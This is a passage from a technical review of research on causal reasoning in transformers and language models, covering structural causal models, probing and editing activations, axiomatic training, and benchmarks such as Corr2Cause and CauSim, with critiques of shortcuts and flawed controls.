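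To settle the matter, the researchers could withhold every string about another 1,000 SCMs as a control and ask the same counterfactual questions about them. If the network still answered correctly, it would be inferring the weights from the labels. The short paper reports no such control, and its design leaves no SCMs for one, because all 59,049 had DATA strings.

Even if the labels reveal nothing, the experiment doesn't show that the network needed interventional data. The causes of a variable always have lower numbers than the variable, and there are no hidden confounders. Anyone who knew this could find the weights from ordinary observations by regressing each variable on the earlier ones. The noise also has the same variance everywhere, and Lampinen and colleagues note that in linear SCMs this alone can make the structure recoverable from observational data. The network could have learned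 both regularities from other SCMs, much as the transformers of Montagna and colleagues took on assumptions from their training data. Varying the order of the variables between SCMs and adding hidden confounders to the held-out SCMs would test whether the network can use reported interventions.

### Reading and editing the network's version of the SCM

Butkus and Kriegeskorte also trained a linear probe, or decoder, to recover each weight from the network's internal state after the last letter of a label. They trained the decoders on 57,049 SCMs and tested them on 1,000 others. The network's training data included both kinds of string for all of these SCMs. Since a weight has three possible values, chance accuracy is about 33 per cent.

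The decoders did little better than chance in the first two layers, which is further evidence against a simple code in the labels. In the middle layers, they recovered w₁₁, the constant for V₁, almost perfectly. For the other nine weights, the best accuracy in any layer ranged from 50 to 77 per cent. The network's answers were far more accurate than that, so it must also hold information about the SCM in a form or place that these decoders miss. Butkus reports that the researchers also used more flexible, nonlinear decoders.

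Decoding shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers edited the network's internal state. They took a question about the SCM labelled A R T Q, in which V₁ has no effect on V₂, and adjusted the state in layer 3 until the decoder read the weight w₁₂ as 1 instead of 0. The network's predictions changed to the correct answers for an SCM with that one weight altered. This is good causal evidence because the researchers changed the representation, not the question. However, the short paper shows only one such edit, and its layer-3 decoder reads this weight correctly just 40 per cent of the time, so the case for a usable internal SCM depends on how reliably such edits work. Butkus refers to more quantitative results in the full paper. In their abstract for the NeurIPS version, Butkus and Kriegeskorte describe the effects of editing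 as predictable.

### Counterfactuals from the prompt alone

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network had stored each SCM in its weights, after thousands of strings about it. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, study a system that the model knows only from the prompt. They use linear regression, which in its simplest form is

y = βx + u

The slope β is the same throughout a prompt but differs between prompts, and u is separate noise for each case. The prompt lists several pairs of x and y, and the question is what y would have been in one of these cases if x had been different. A model can answer in three steps:

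1. Estimate β from all the pairs.
2. Work out the noise in the chosen case, u = y − βx. This is called noise abduction.
3. Keep that noise and change x to x′, so that y′ = βx′ + u = y + β(x′ − x).

Suppose the pairs follow y = 2x plus noise, and the chosen case has x = 3 and y = 7, so its noise is 1. If x had been 5 in that case, y would have been 11. For a new case with x = 5, the best prediction is 10. A model that had learned only ordinary regression would also give 10 for the counterfactual, which is 1 too low because it leaves out the noise.

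In the last formula, if the estimate of the slope β is wrong by 0.5, the answer is wrong by 0.5 times the change in x. The test is therefore too easy when the change is small, because even a poor estimate of the slope gives a good answer, and so does repeating the original y. To show that a model infers the slope, one has to change x by a large amount or compare the model's answers with the original y.

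Miller and colleagues found that transformers can carry out this kind of reasoning, and that performance depended on attention, the network's depth and the diversity of its training data. Attention and depth probably matter because attention can retrieve the observed y from earlier in the prompt, and several layers let the network estimate the slope before using it to work out the noise. Diversity probably matters because a network trained on only a few slopes could memorise them and choose the closest, which would fail with a new slope. Lampinen and colleagues' agent also needed varied training data, although its task was very different.

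To connect the task with language models, Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining uses a mixture of sequences from different distributions, and that training can shuffle these sequences freely. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti allows data whose order doesn't matter to be treated as independent draws given some hidden variable. The model must then infer that variable, as it infers β. This describes separate documents reasonably well, but it fits less well inside a document, where the sentences of a story or an argument depend on their order.

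Both studies of counterfactuals also assume that noise is added to the outcome and stays the same when the cause changes. This assumption makes the answers exact. In the patient example, neither records nor trials could show how the noise entered the mechanism. A network trained on worked answers learns the experimenter's choice of mechanism along with the method of inference.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network processed about 174 million INFERENCE strings in training, all with exactly correct values. Web text rarely supplies such answers. When a historian writes about what would have happened if a war had been avoided, or a doctor writes about whether a patient would have lived, nobody can observe the answer. An ideal predictor of that text would reproduce the writers' judgements, including their mistakes. The closest thing on the web to an exact counterfactual comes from systems that people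 can rerun under the same conditions, such as a computer program with one line changed.

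## Learning causal rules from stated examples

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network had to work out each SCM from samples, but in other experiments each training item contains a description in words of the arrows in a small graph, a question about the graph and the answer. For the patient example, the description might be "Severity causes treatment, and treatment causes recovery", followed by the question "Does severity cause recovery?" The answer, yes, follows from the two statements in the description.

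### Stated rules and sampled data

When the text states the causal graph, the model doesn't have to infer it from data. Samples from a causal system, such as patient records, don't state the graph and may fit more than one. Each item also uses a new graph, so the model can't rely on remembered arrows and has to learn a procedure for getting from stated arrows to an answer. Success therefore shows that a model can follow a causal rule, but even a model with a perfect score might still be unable to discover causes from data, for example to tell from hospital records whether a drug works.

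Vashishtha and colleagues, who revised their paper in 2025, draw the same line. In their method, axiomatic training, a model learns a rule from many demonstrations instead of inferring it from data values. One of their rules is transitivity: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. An item consists of a premise, a hypothesis and a label, as in these two invented examples:

```
Q causes m7. m7 causes K. R causes K. Does Q cause K?: Yes
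Q causes m7. m7 causes K. R causes K. Does Q cause R?: No
```

The graph is Q → m7 → K ← R. The arrows from Q lead to m7 and then K, where they stop, so Q causes K but not R. This rule isn't specific to causation, because replacing "causes" with "is an ancestor of" in every item wouldn't change any answer.

Their other rule, d-separation, depends on what each path looks like:

```
kT causes 5C. w causes 5C. w causes R2.
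Are kT and R2 d-separated?: Yes
Are kT and R2 d-separated given {5C}?: No
Are kT and R2 d-separated given {5C, w}?: Yes
```

The only path is kT → 5C ← w → R2. The collider at 5C blocks it at first. Fixing 5C opens the path, and fixing w as well blocks it again, because w is a fork.

### Flipped arrows and word order

To teach transitivity, Vashishtha and colleagues trained their 67-million-parameter transformer on about 175,000 items. The graphs were chains of three to six variables whose names were random strings of one to three characters. One training set had only forward chains, in which every arrow pointed to the next variable in the text. Another mixed 132,000 forward items with 42,000 in which each arrow had a 50% chance of pointing backwards.

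They also varied the position encoding, which gives a transformer information about the order of tokens. Rotary encoding represents the distance between tokens. A model with no position encoding can still infer some information about order, because each token draws only on earlier ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the largest graphs in each test, where random guessing would score 50. GPT-4, now an old model, answered without examples in its prompt.

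| Test | Forward only, rotary | Mixed, rotary | Mixed, no encoding | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chain, 15 variables | 79 | 78 | 66 | 89 |
| Randomly flipped chain, 15 | 55 | 71 | 73 | 86 |
| Fully reversed chain, 6 | 20 | 98 | 91 | 92 |
| Flipped chain with shuffled sentences, 9 | 61 | 76 | 73 | 90 |
| Branching graph, 12 | 62 | 68 | 64 | 86 |
| Forward chain with longer names, 9 | 62 | 48 | 69 | 100 |

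The forward-only models almost certainly learned the template of the training items. In a forward chain, the answer is yes whenever the supposed cause appears before the supposed effect in the text, and this shortcut works for chains of any length. Their score of 79 per cent on chains of 15 variables is therefore not evidence that they learned transitivity.

Reversed chains reveal when a model is using word order as a shortcut. In a chain such as "m7 causes Q. K causes m7", word order gives the right answer for only one pair of variables. If the questions cover all pairs evenly, a model using word order would score 33 per cent with three variables, 17 with four, 10 with five and 7 with six. The forward-only model without position encoding scored 41, 24, 18 and 13, all below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

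Randomly flipped arrows make word order unreliable in training, and the mixed models did well on reversed chains. However, the training set in the table probably contained some fully reversed chains. Vashishtha and colleagues describe such chains as absent from training, but they also report about 12,000 in a second mixed training set, where the random flips happened to reverse every arrow in a chain.

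Long flipped chains are also easier than their length suggests. Two distant variables are causally connected only if every arrow between them points the same way, which is rare. In a 15-variable chain with random arrows, 54 per cent of the causally connected pairs are neighbours, and 79 per cent are at most two arrows apart. Most questions whose answer is yes therefore need little or no chaining.

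The results on shuffled sentences answer the objection better. The training data contained no shuffled premises, yet the mixed rotary model scored 95 per cent with four variables and 76 per cent with nine, well above the forward-only model. A long forward chain with shuffled sentences would be a harder test, because neither word order nor short paths would help.

The branching result is weaker than a comparison with chance suggests. Even the forward-only model scored 62 per cent, although its training left it worse than chance on reversed chains, so training with flipped arrows added only six points.

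The rotary model failed altogether when variable names were longer. Its accuracy was 51 per cent even with three variables, whereas the mixed model without position encoding got every answer right at that size. Longer names don't alter the graph, but they put more tokens between variables. The rotary model probably relied on the token spacing in its training items, which is a feature of the template.

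### D-separation and transfer to a pretrained model

Word order helps much less with d-separation, and the small models' limits are clear on this task. With rotary encoding, accuracy on flipped chains was 92 per cent at ten variables but 58 per cent at 14. On branching graphs, it fell from 70 per cent at five variables to 52 per cent at 12. The training graphs had at most six variables, so the model learned something that extends to larger graphs. But if it had learned the full rule, a few more variables wouldn't have brought its accuracy close to chance.

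Vashishtha and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same kind of items. Its accuracy on the branching d-separation test rose from chance to 80 per cent with five variables and 67 per cent with twelve. They then tested the model on two benchmarks it had not trained on.

CLEAR tests whether models understand causal graphs, using several question formats. After Llama was trained on d-separation, its score on CLEAR's d-separation questions rose from 60 to 70 per cent for yes/no questions and from 33 to 50 per cent for multiple choice. The multiple-choice gain is more interesting because the training items had only yes/no answers. However, all the published scores are close to multiples of 1/30, which suggests a small test. With 30 questions, the yes/no gain would be three more correct answers.

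Corr2Cause is less similar to the training items. Each problem lists which of three to six variables correlate and which are independent, and the model must judge whether a causal claim follows. Llama's accuracy rose only from 67 to 70 per cent, but accuracy is a poor measure here because most of the claims are invalid. The published figures imply that about 15 per cent are valid, so a model that rejected every claim would score about 85 per cent. Before the extra training, 14 per cent of the claims Llama accepted were valid, no better than if it had accepted claims at random. After training on transitivity, 28 per cent of the claims it accepted were valid, and it accepted 57 per cent of all the valid claims, up from 23. Training on d-separation barely helped, raising these figures to 17 and 24 per cent, although that run used 175,000 items rather than 300,000.

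The transitivity gain can't come from memorising the benchmark's wording during fine-tuning. That is a concern for models trained on Corr2Cause itself, which often fail when the items are reworded. But Llama's pretraining data already included a great deal of web text about cause and effect, so the result doesn't show that the stated rules alone were enough to produce the gain.

### When a constant answer passes the test

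Deshmukh and Gupta (2026), in *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning*, used a similar method to train Gemma 3 270M, a small pretrained model. Their transitivity model answered "yes" to every question. It therefore scored 100 per cent on chains of 7 to 15 variables, where the right answer was always "yes", and 2 per cent on branching graphs, where it was nearly always "no".

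They then added a "semantic loss" to the training penalty and concluded that the new model had learned to reason about structure. It averaged 70.4 per cent over five tests, but by their own figures, always answering no would have averaged 72 per cent. As they define it for transitivity, the new term penalises a low probability for the right answer. The ordinary penalty already does this, so the new term gives the model no new information about the graph.

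A further test included chains with a missing link and irrelevant extra variables. These are good controls because a model can't pass them by noticing that a premise resembles a chain. According to the published scores, the trained model got 83 per cent of the yes questions right and 38 per cent of the no questions. Gemma without this training got 75 and 46 per cent, so the training did not improve the average of the two scores.

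### Causal simulators written as code

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) states the mechanisms as well as the arrows of the causal graph. Each prompt contains a whole structural causal model, written as a short Python program, and a question about what an intervention would do or what would have happened in a particular case. Running the program gives the right answer.

A language model, usually GPT-5, writes these programs one variable at a time. It reads a summary of the current SCM, proposes a new variable with its causes and effects, and writes the code for it. An ordinary program then checks that the graph has no loops, that no noise term affects two variables and that the code runs. This step-by-step method matters for large graphs. When asked for 20 connected variables at once, GPT-5 met every requirement in 50 of 100 attempts, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did so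 in 5.

Astorga and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on SCMs with nonsense names and two, four, six or eight variables. The model wrote out solutions, and they fine-tuned it on those that reached the right answer. In their best curriculum, the model trained on two-variable SCMs first, and the improved model then wrote the solutions for the next size. This worked better than training only on the smallest or only on the largest SCMs, and better than having the original model write all the solutions in advance.

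All four schemes used 64,800 questions, but they may have produced different numbers of training examples because the researchers discarded wrong solutions. Before training, the larger Qwen2.5-7B solved about 60 per cent of counterfactual questions with two variables and about 10 per cent with eight. A scheme that starts with large SCMs therefore gives the model far fewer correct solutions to learn from, which could explain much of the curriculum's advantage. Lu and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning on causal questions helped only models that could already reason well enough.

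With the best curriculum and more questions, accuracy on new nonsense SCMs of one to ten variables rose from 15 to 39 per cent. On SCMs about medicine, which the model had not trained on, it rose from 18 to 31 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 45 per cent on the nonsense SCMs and 61 per cent on the medical ones. These scores are surprisingly low for such a strong model tracing a short program, so the strict output format may have lowered them.

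### From code to prose

Astorga and colleagues also had a language model translate the programs into prose. Averaged over the ten graph sizes, accuracy on medical SCMs in prose was:

- 12 per cent before training
- 19 per cent after training on nonsense SCMs in prose
- 31 per cent after training on nonsense SCMs in code
- 34 per cent after training on code and then prose

Training on code helped more with prose than training on prose did. This may be because the model solved more of the code questions and so had more correct solutions to learn from. The last model also had twice as many training questions as the others, which may account for its small lead. The prose stays close to the program, with sentences such as "The inputs to f_MEVU are u_mevu, BELU", so although the transfer shows that the model doesn't need Python syntax, it doesn't show that the model could extract a mechanism from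 a medical article.

Astorga and colleagues accept that a model could score well by using templates or regularities in wording. Despite the new names and medical vocabulary, the model could still have learned patterns specific to the generator, because the test SCMs come from the same process and have the same three graph shapes. Tests from other sources are more informative. On causal questions built from school mathematics problems, counterfactual accuracy rose from 23 to 36 per cent, but intervention accuracy rose only from 14 to 16 per cent. On ASIA, a standard medical network that the researchers converted to code, overall accuracy rose from 4 to 15.5 per cent.

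Astorga and colleagues used a deliberately narrow template to make two training sets without a language model. Every effect combined its causes by OR in one set and by XOR (true when an odd number of inputs are true) in the other. Counterfactual accuracy, averaged over four outside tests, was 11 per cent before training and 11 and 12 per cent after training on these sets, compared with 18 per cent after training on the SCMs that GPT-5 wrote. Varied mechanisms seem to matter for transfer, though a hand-written generator could also include more than one mechanism.

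The number of different SCMs mattered much less. With the total number of questions fixed, training on 20 series of SCMs gave results within about half a percentage point of training on 180. Lampinen and colleagues' agent needed a wide variety of graphs because it had to discover each one by experiment. Here the SCM is given in the prompt, so the model only has to get better at tracing it.

Some of that improvement may reflect greater reliability rather than new ability. Astorga and colleagues gave the models several attempts at each ASIA question and counted it as correct if any attempt was right. The untrained model scored 22 per cent and the trained one 23.5 per cent, so the untrained model could already answer nearly as many questions, but less consistently.

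## Where models follow correlation or fail to combine causes

In the patient example, the treatment helps everyone, yet treated patients recover less often because doctors mostly treat severe cases. Xun generated many worlds like this, where correlation and causal effect have opposite signs, to test which one a language model follows. When the prompt contained only observational records, the model usually followed the correlation. Even an ideal predictor might have got the sign of the effect wrong on some of these tests, so the model's errors may not all be failures of causal reasoning.

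### Correlation and effect with opposite signs

Each test world is an SCM with 5 to 12 variables, including a cause X and an effect Y with a hidden confounder Z:

X = 0.9A tanh(Z) + 0.44U₁

Y = −0.9B tanh(Z) + C tanh(X) + 0.3U₂

A, B and C are positive, U₁ and U₂ are noise, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. A high Z raises X and lowers Y, so in observational records a high X tends to come with a low Y. But intervening to set X high raises Y.

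Xun trained transformers with 25.7 million parameters from scratch. Each prompt contains a few records from one world and a query for Y under do(X=x). Xun ran the query for five values of x between −1 and 1 and fitted a line to the answers. Xun counted a slope above 0.05 as right, a slope below −0.05 as reversed, and anything in between as flat.

The first experiment varied the share of interventional samples in training from 0 to 1, while the prompts contained only observational records. As the share rose, the model got the sign right in 50, 30, 20, 40, 40 and 40 per cent of worlds. The slope grew in size from 0.17 to 0.38 but stayed negative. Each level had only ten worlds, so the small differences in accuracy mean little, but the results show no evidence that more interventional training helped.

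Xun then trained models on interventional samples only and varied the records in the prompt. The results cover the same 50 worlds:

| Records in the prompt | Right | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observational and interventional | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional | 41 | 5 | 4 |
| Interventional, harder training worlds | 40 | 6 | 4 |

Some reversals will occur by chance because each interventional record is a single noisy draw, in which Z and the other noise still vary after someone sets X. Xun simulated a perfect interpolator, which fits the best line through four such records, and it got the sign wrong 26 per cent of the time. Averaging the answers over eight fresh sets of records reduced this to 9 per cent, or between four and five worlds in 50. The main results use this averaging, so the four reversals with interventional records are no more than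 one would expect from noise.

### Prompts with only observational records

When Z is hidden, observational records do not determine the effect of X on Y, so the ideal predictor has to rely on how often a negative correlation went with a negative effect in training. Xun notes that the correlation had the right sign for most training questions, because only about one in n pairs of variables was confounded in a world with n variables. But the test uses only worlds where the correlation has the wrong sign.

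Suppose that nine in ten training questions with a negative correlation concern a pair whose true slope is −0.5, and the rest concern a confounded pair whose true slope is +0.57, the average in the test worlds. If the records look alike, the best answer over the whole training distribution is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.57 = −0.39, which would count as reversed in every test world. More interventional samples in training would not change this answer, because they add no information about the world in the prompt.

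Xun also says that every training world had a positive causal effect. If this were true of every question, an ideal predictor would never give a negative slope, and the 29 reversals would be real errors. The two descriptions of the training data are compatible only if the confounded pair was the only one whose effect had to be positive. One of Xun's controls supports this reading. A model trained without records in the prompt gave an almost flat line, with a slope of 0.018, as expected if the effects in training averaged nearly zero.

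The results with purely observational prompts show that training on interventions in many worlds doesn't reveal the direction of an effect in a new, confounded world. The causal hierarchy theorem gives good reason to expect this, so the results aren't evidence that the model reasons badly.

### Prompts with both kinds of record

The mixed prompts are a better test, because their interventional records bear directly on the question. In training, these prompts contained four observational records and two interventional ones. Xun's noise estimate of 9 per cent assumes four interventional records, so it is too low here. Based on the number of records alone, 12 per cent, or six worlds in 50, would be closer. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain all 19 reversals.

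With the observational records deleted from the prompts, the model trained on mixed prompts got seven of nine worlds right, and its average slope rose from −0.09 to +0.56 of the true slope. In a larger test, Xun gave the model four interventional records and varied the number of observational ones. Among the 37 worlds where every version gave a readable answer, the model got 31 right with one observational record, 22 with two and 17 with four. Reversals rose from 1 to 3 to 11.

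To test whether the records' content mattered, Xun also replaced them with other numbers in the same format. Out of 33 worlds, the model got 16 right with the true observational records, 21 with records from another world, 20 with records whose correlations had been scrambled, and 25 with zeros. So the model was responding to the numbers, not just to the length or layout of the prompt.

Xun concludes that the model can use interventional evidence, but that observational evidence stops it from doing so. The deletion test supports the claim that the model has this ability. It doesn't show that the model weighs the evidence badly, because an ideal predictor would also change its answer. The earlier odds were nine to one in favour of a negative effect. If interventional records point to a positive effect and their sign is right 74 per cent of the time, the odds become 9 × 0.26 to 1 × 0.74, so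 a negative effect still has a probability of 76 per cent. Averaging over eight sets of records would not help, because each answer relies on the same prior odds.

Doubling the number of interventional records in the prompt from two to four did not help the model. This suggests a real failure, since an ideal predictor would have used the extra evidence. But the model had trained only on prompts with two records, and Xun reports the same counts and averages, to three decimal places, for both versions. Such exact agreement between different prompts is odd, so the test is worth repeating.

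In the other result, after retraining with the signs of the effects randomised, the model with only interventional records produced slopes averaging 74 per cent of the true ones, but the model with mixed records gave slopes close to zero. On worlds typical of its training, an ideal predictor shouldn't lose accuracy when a prompt contains additional relevant records. The mixed prompts had fewer interventional records, though, and the test worlds may not have been typical. To check whether the near-zero slopes are a failure of the model, one could sample many SCMs from the generator and weight each by how well it fits the records. This would give ideal answers to compare with the model's, using worlds not chosen for their signs.

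### A bias towards positive effects

The 41 correct worlds are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the true effect was positive in all 50. Xun tested the models on SCMs from CLadder, where effects can have either sign. The model trained on interventional records gave a positive slope in 24 of the 27 confounded worlds with a negative effect. Its answers did vary with the size of positive effects, but much of its success in the main test could have come from a tendency to answer "positive".

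Randomising the signs in training is a good control for this. The retrained model's success in the kind of world it was trained on shows that a transformer can learn to infer the direction of an effect from interventions. That ability transferred only partly to CLadder, where the model's answers were still about 0.21 too high on average.

Xun also trained models with 0.93 billion parameters. The larger model trained on mixed records reversed the sign in 14 of the 44 worlds where its answer was readable, compared with 3 of 50 for the one trained on interventional records alone. Mixed records still led to more reversals, but the larger interventional-only model got only 14 worlds right, compared with 41 for the smaller one, and gave flat answers in 33. Of the worlds that the smaller mixed model had reversed, 17 had readable answers from the larger mixed model, which reversed 6 of them, about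 as many as chance would predict. The larger models mostly failed to learn the task, perhaps because Xun used a lower learning rate and the same number of training steps, so it is hard to draw conclusions about scale from these results.

### Learning mechanisms without combining them

Xun's models see each test world only in the prompt, but the models in *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, a 2026 workshop paper, learn about a world through fine-tuning. The researchers write a causal graph with Boolean mechanisms, which compute true or false values from other true or false values, and turn its output into text. They then test the models on prediction, association and intervention.

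The models learned individual mechanisms. They could also handle a shifted distribution if training included some examples from it, but this is a fairly mild test of generalisation. They struggled to combine mechanisms into new causal chains, deal with new scenario structures and transfer what they had learned to related tasks. For instance, a model might learn that a switch turns on a pump and that the pump fills a tank, but fail to predict what happens to the tank when someone sets the switch.

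The researchers suggest that language models store local causal information without forming an accurate causal model. This is plausible, but the failures could have other explanations. Balesni and colleagues' fine-tuned models could usually combine facts if they wrote out the steps, but not if they had to answer immediately, so a model can fail even when it has all the information it needs.

### Inferring causes from the order of words

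In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can infer causes from other facts in their training text. They drew a causal graph over 100 invented events (event1 to event100) and wrote sentences about which event came first, which happened in the same place, and what would have happened otherwise. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models on these sentences and then asked which events cause which.

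In one training set, the earlier event always came first in the sentence, as in "event5 preceded event9". The 7-billion-parameter model trained on it identified 93 per cent of the true causal links when the test statement named the cause first ("event5 causes event9"), but only 2 per cent when it named the effect first ("event9 is caused by event5"). Training on sentences like "event9 followed event5", which give the same information in the opposite order, reversed the pattern, and the model scored 0 per cent when the cause came first and 100 per cent when the effect did. The model had learned the order of the names, regardless of what the sentence meant. Models with 13 and 70 billion parameters did the same.

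Switching the order in as few as 10 per cent of the training sentences reduced this effect considerably. With fully randomised order, the smallest model could draw some correct conclusions:

| Training sentences | Correct conclusion | Accuracy (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happened before Y | Y does not cause X | 76.9 | 50 |
| X and Y happened in different places | Neither causes the other | 84.5 | 33.3 |
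| Without X, Y would not have happened | X causes Y | 28.7 | 33.3 |
| Without X, Y would still have happened | X does not cause Y | 53.5 | 50 |

The models' failure with counterfactuals is striking because "without X, Y would not have happened" is close to what people mean when they say X caused Y. Larger models score above chance on the last row but not on the third.

Joshi and colleagues also report that the models commit the post hoc fallacy, inferring that X causes Y because X came first. All the models did this more often than chance, and larger ones did it more. But the researchers measured it only on pairs in which X does cause Y in the hidden graph, so each "error" was a true conclusion that the sentence about timing did not justify. The models may also have had other evidence, because the generator places events from the same causal chain in the same document, which makes pairs that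 often appear together more likely to be causally linked. A cleaner test would use pairs in which X comes first but has no effect on Y.

The proposed remedy has the same problem. For some pairs of events, the researchers added explicit statements about whether one event caused the other. The model then more often answered that the remaining pairs had no causal link, although they did. It had become more cautious, which is reasonable if timing is the only evidence, but no better at finding causes.

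The order effect also appears in more natural text. *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and two other models from 2024 on short stories that state each causal link outright. GPT-4o did well when causes came before effects in the story and much worse when the order was reversed. When GPT-4o extracted a causal graph from the story and a program read the answer off the graph, the answers were equally accurate in both directions. The benefit disappeared when the researchers gave the model the graph and the story together. The model could therefore work out the causal structure of a story and still base its answer on the order of the sentences.

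### Corr2Cause and its altered questions

The best-known example of a brittle success comes from Corr2Cause, the benchmark on which Vashishtha and colleagues later tested Llama. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave every question in it an exact answer. They found all the causal graphs that fit each list of correlations and independences, and counted a causal claim as valid only if it held in all of them.

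Suppose A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. With no hidden variables, only the collider A → C ← B fits, so "A directly causes C" is valid. If A and B instead correlate with each other and become independent once C is fixed, the chains A → C → B and B → C → A and the fork A ← C → B all fit. "A directly causes C" is then invalid because it is false in two of these three graphs.

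Jin and colleagues score models by F1, which combines the share of accepted claims that are valid with the share of valid claims that the model accepts. Accepting every claim gives an F1 of about 26. The April 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 29. After fine-tuning on about 206,000 questions, the best model, a version of RoBERTa, scored 94.7. But its score fell to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the causal claims, and to 67.9 when they reversed the alphabet in the variable names, changing A to Z and B to Y. GPT2-Large's score fell from 94.3 to 32.0 on the renamed questions.

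These drops show that the models had not learned a rule they could apply in any wording, but they may still have learned something about causal structure. The training claims used only six sentence templates, so a model could have learned the right calculation for each template without learning to recognise the same claim in other words.

The renaming test may also have exposed an unintended cue in the generated data. Jin and colleagues build their graphs with arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. If the letters follow this order, the cause has the earlier letter in every valid claim that one variable causes another. A model could use this cue to rule out many claims, but it would then reject valid ones when the alphabet was reversed. RoBERTa's errors partly fit this explanation. On claims of indirect causation, it accepted nearly all the valid ones before the renaming and fewer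 than a third afterwards, though most of the claims it accepted were still valid. Shuffling the letters during training, as Lu and colleagues do with their variable names, would remove the cue.

Later models did much better without fine-tuning. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025), o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason in text before they answer, scored 66.3 and 64.6 on the original test questions. A prompt that divided the task into four stages raised these scores to 83.8 and 79.8. The models can't have learned the templates from fine-tuning, but the benchmark was public and might have been in their training data. The low scores of 2023 are therefore a poor guide to what language models can do now.

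Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that fine-tuning faces a fundamental limit on this task. Their theorem covers predictors that compute a score from a fixed representation of the text and have bounded sensitivity to small differences. As graphs grow, descriptions of two different graphs can become almost identical, so such a predictor gives them almost the same score.

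However, their main example is a chain and a fork that produce the same list of correlations and, they say, require opposite labels. Under Corr2Cause's rules, identical lists always require the same label. They also extend the benchmark to 24 variables, but every claim in the extension is invalid, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100 per cent. Neither the example nor the extension is good evidence that fine-tuning cannot work.

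### Why similar experiments succeeded

Joshi and colleagues' models could not infer causal statements from counterfactual ones, whereas Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network answered counterfactual questions almost perfectly about systems for which it had seen only samples. This is probably because Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network could learn from other SCMs how to get from samples to counterfactual answers, while the fine-tuning text in Joshi and colleagues' counterfactual test never showed how a counterfactual statement relates to a causal one. Their models had to rely on pretraining for that rule and apply it to facts stored in their weights. Adding the causal links for half of the event pairs to the counterfactual fine-tuning text, then testing the models on the other half, would show whether the lack of such examples was the obstacle.

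The systems also differed in how much could be learned from the evidence. In Butkus and Kriegeskorte's experiment, even ordinary observations were enough to determine the mechanisms. Xun's observational prompts were not enough to determine the direction of the effect, and Xun tested the models only on cases where the usual guess was wrong. A transformer that learned the best available strategy in both experiments could therefore seem good at causal reasoning in the first and poor at it in the second.

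Whether models write out intermediate steps explains some of the remaining conflict. Prystawski and colleagues' models combined links much better when they generated the intermediate variables, and the models that did best on Corr2Cause also wrote out their reasoning. But steps help only if the model relies on them. Yamin and colleagues' model had the correct graph in its prompt and still relied on the order in which the story presented events.

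The variety of the training data also matters, because models drop shortcuts that stop working. Joshi and colleagues weakened the order effect by rewriting a tenth of their sentences, and flipping arrows had much the same effect on Vashishtha and colleagues' small transformers, though neither change added information about what causes what.

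## Whether the model represents the causal graph internally

A network that relies on a shortcut and a network that reasons from causes can give the same answers to every test question. Researchers therefore also look inside the network, where the evidence can bear on three different claims:

- The model predicts well.
- Its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, carry information about the causal system.
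- It uses that information to produce its answers.

A model trained on the patient records could predict recovery accurately, and a researcher could decode severity from its activations, but its predictions might still depend on something other than severity.

### Reading activations and editing them

The usual tool is the linear probe, which predicts a property of the prompt, ŷ, from the activations:

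ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the network, W and b are fitted numbers, and g converts the result into, for example, a probability. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network. If the probe is accurate on new prompts, the activations contain the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract. But the network may not use this information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that it may be left over from earlier processing.

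If a linear probe fails to find the causal graph, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because the information may be present in a form that no linear probe can detect (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). A more flexible probe might find the graph, but it might also compute part of it itself. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) reports that a trained decoder can recover causal graphs from the middle layers of TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network. Those layers clearly contain useful causal information, but the decoder, rather than TabPFN, may assemble it into a graph.

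To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers edit its activations and see how its answers change. They can delete the information, push the activations along the direction the probe reads (steering), or swap in activations from another prompt (patching).

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show how much the results of reading and editing a model's internal state can differ. They trained transformers to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The standard formula divides N by B^D, rounds down, and takes the remainder after dividing by B. The models got 99.83 per cent of answers right on new pairs of N and B. At the place in the prompt where D appears, a probe recovered N/B^D with an R² of 0.96 (1 is perfect), which is consistent with the network following the formula.

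However, probes could also recover the intermediate quantities fairly well from untrained networks. Darade and Thorat then patched the connection from D's place in the prompt to the answer. If this connection carried N/B^D, patching from a prompt with a different N or B should have changed the answer. It never did, but patching from a prompt with a different D produced that prompt's answer 99.84 per cent of the time, so the connection carried only the digit's position.

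The opposite also happens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that patching some activations in a network that counts objects in images changed its answer, although probes could read little about the count from those activations.

An edit can also fail even if the model uses the variable. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) probed Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight stages of training. The probes were almost perfect from the earliest stage. Steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, and made the answers worse in four. This is good evidence that a readable variable isn't always easy to control. But the models may still use the variable, since the best direction for reading it need not be the one that later layers rely on.

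A successful edit is most convincing when a theory predicts in advance which answers should change and by how much, because otherwise the edit may only have disrupted the network.

### When the order of the tokens is the graph

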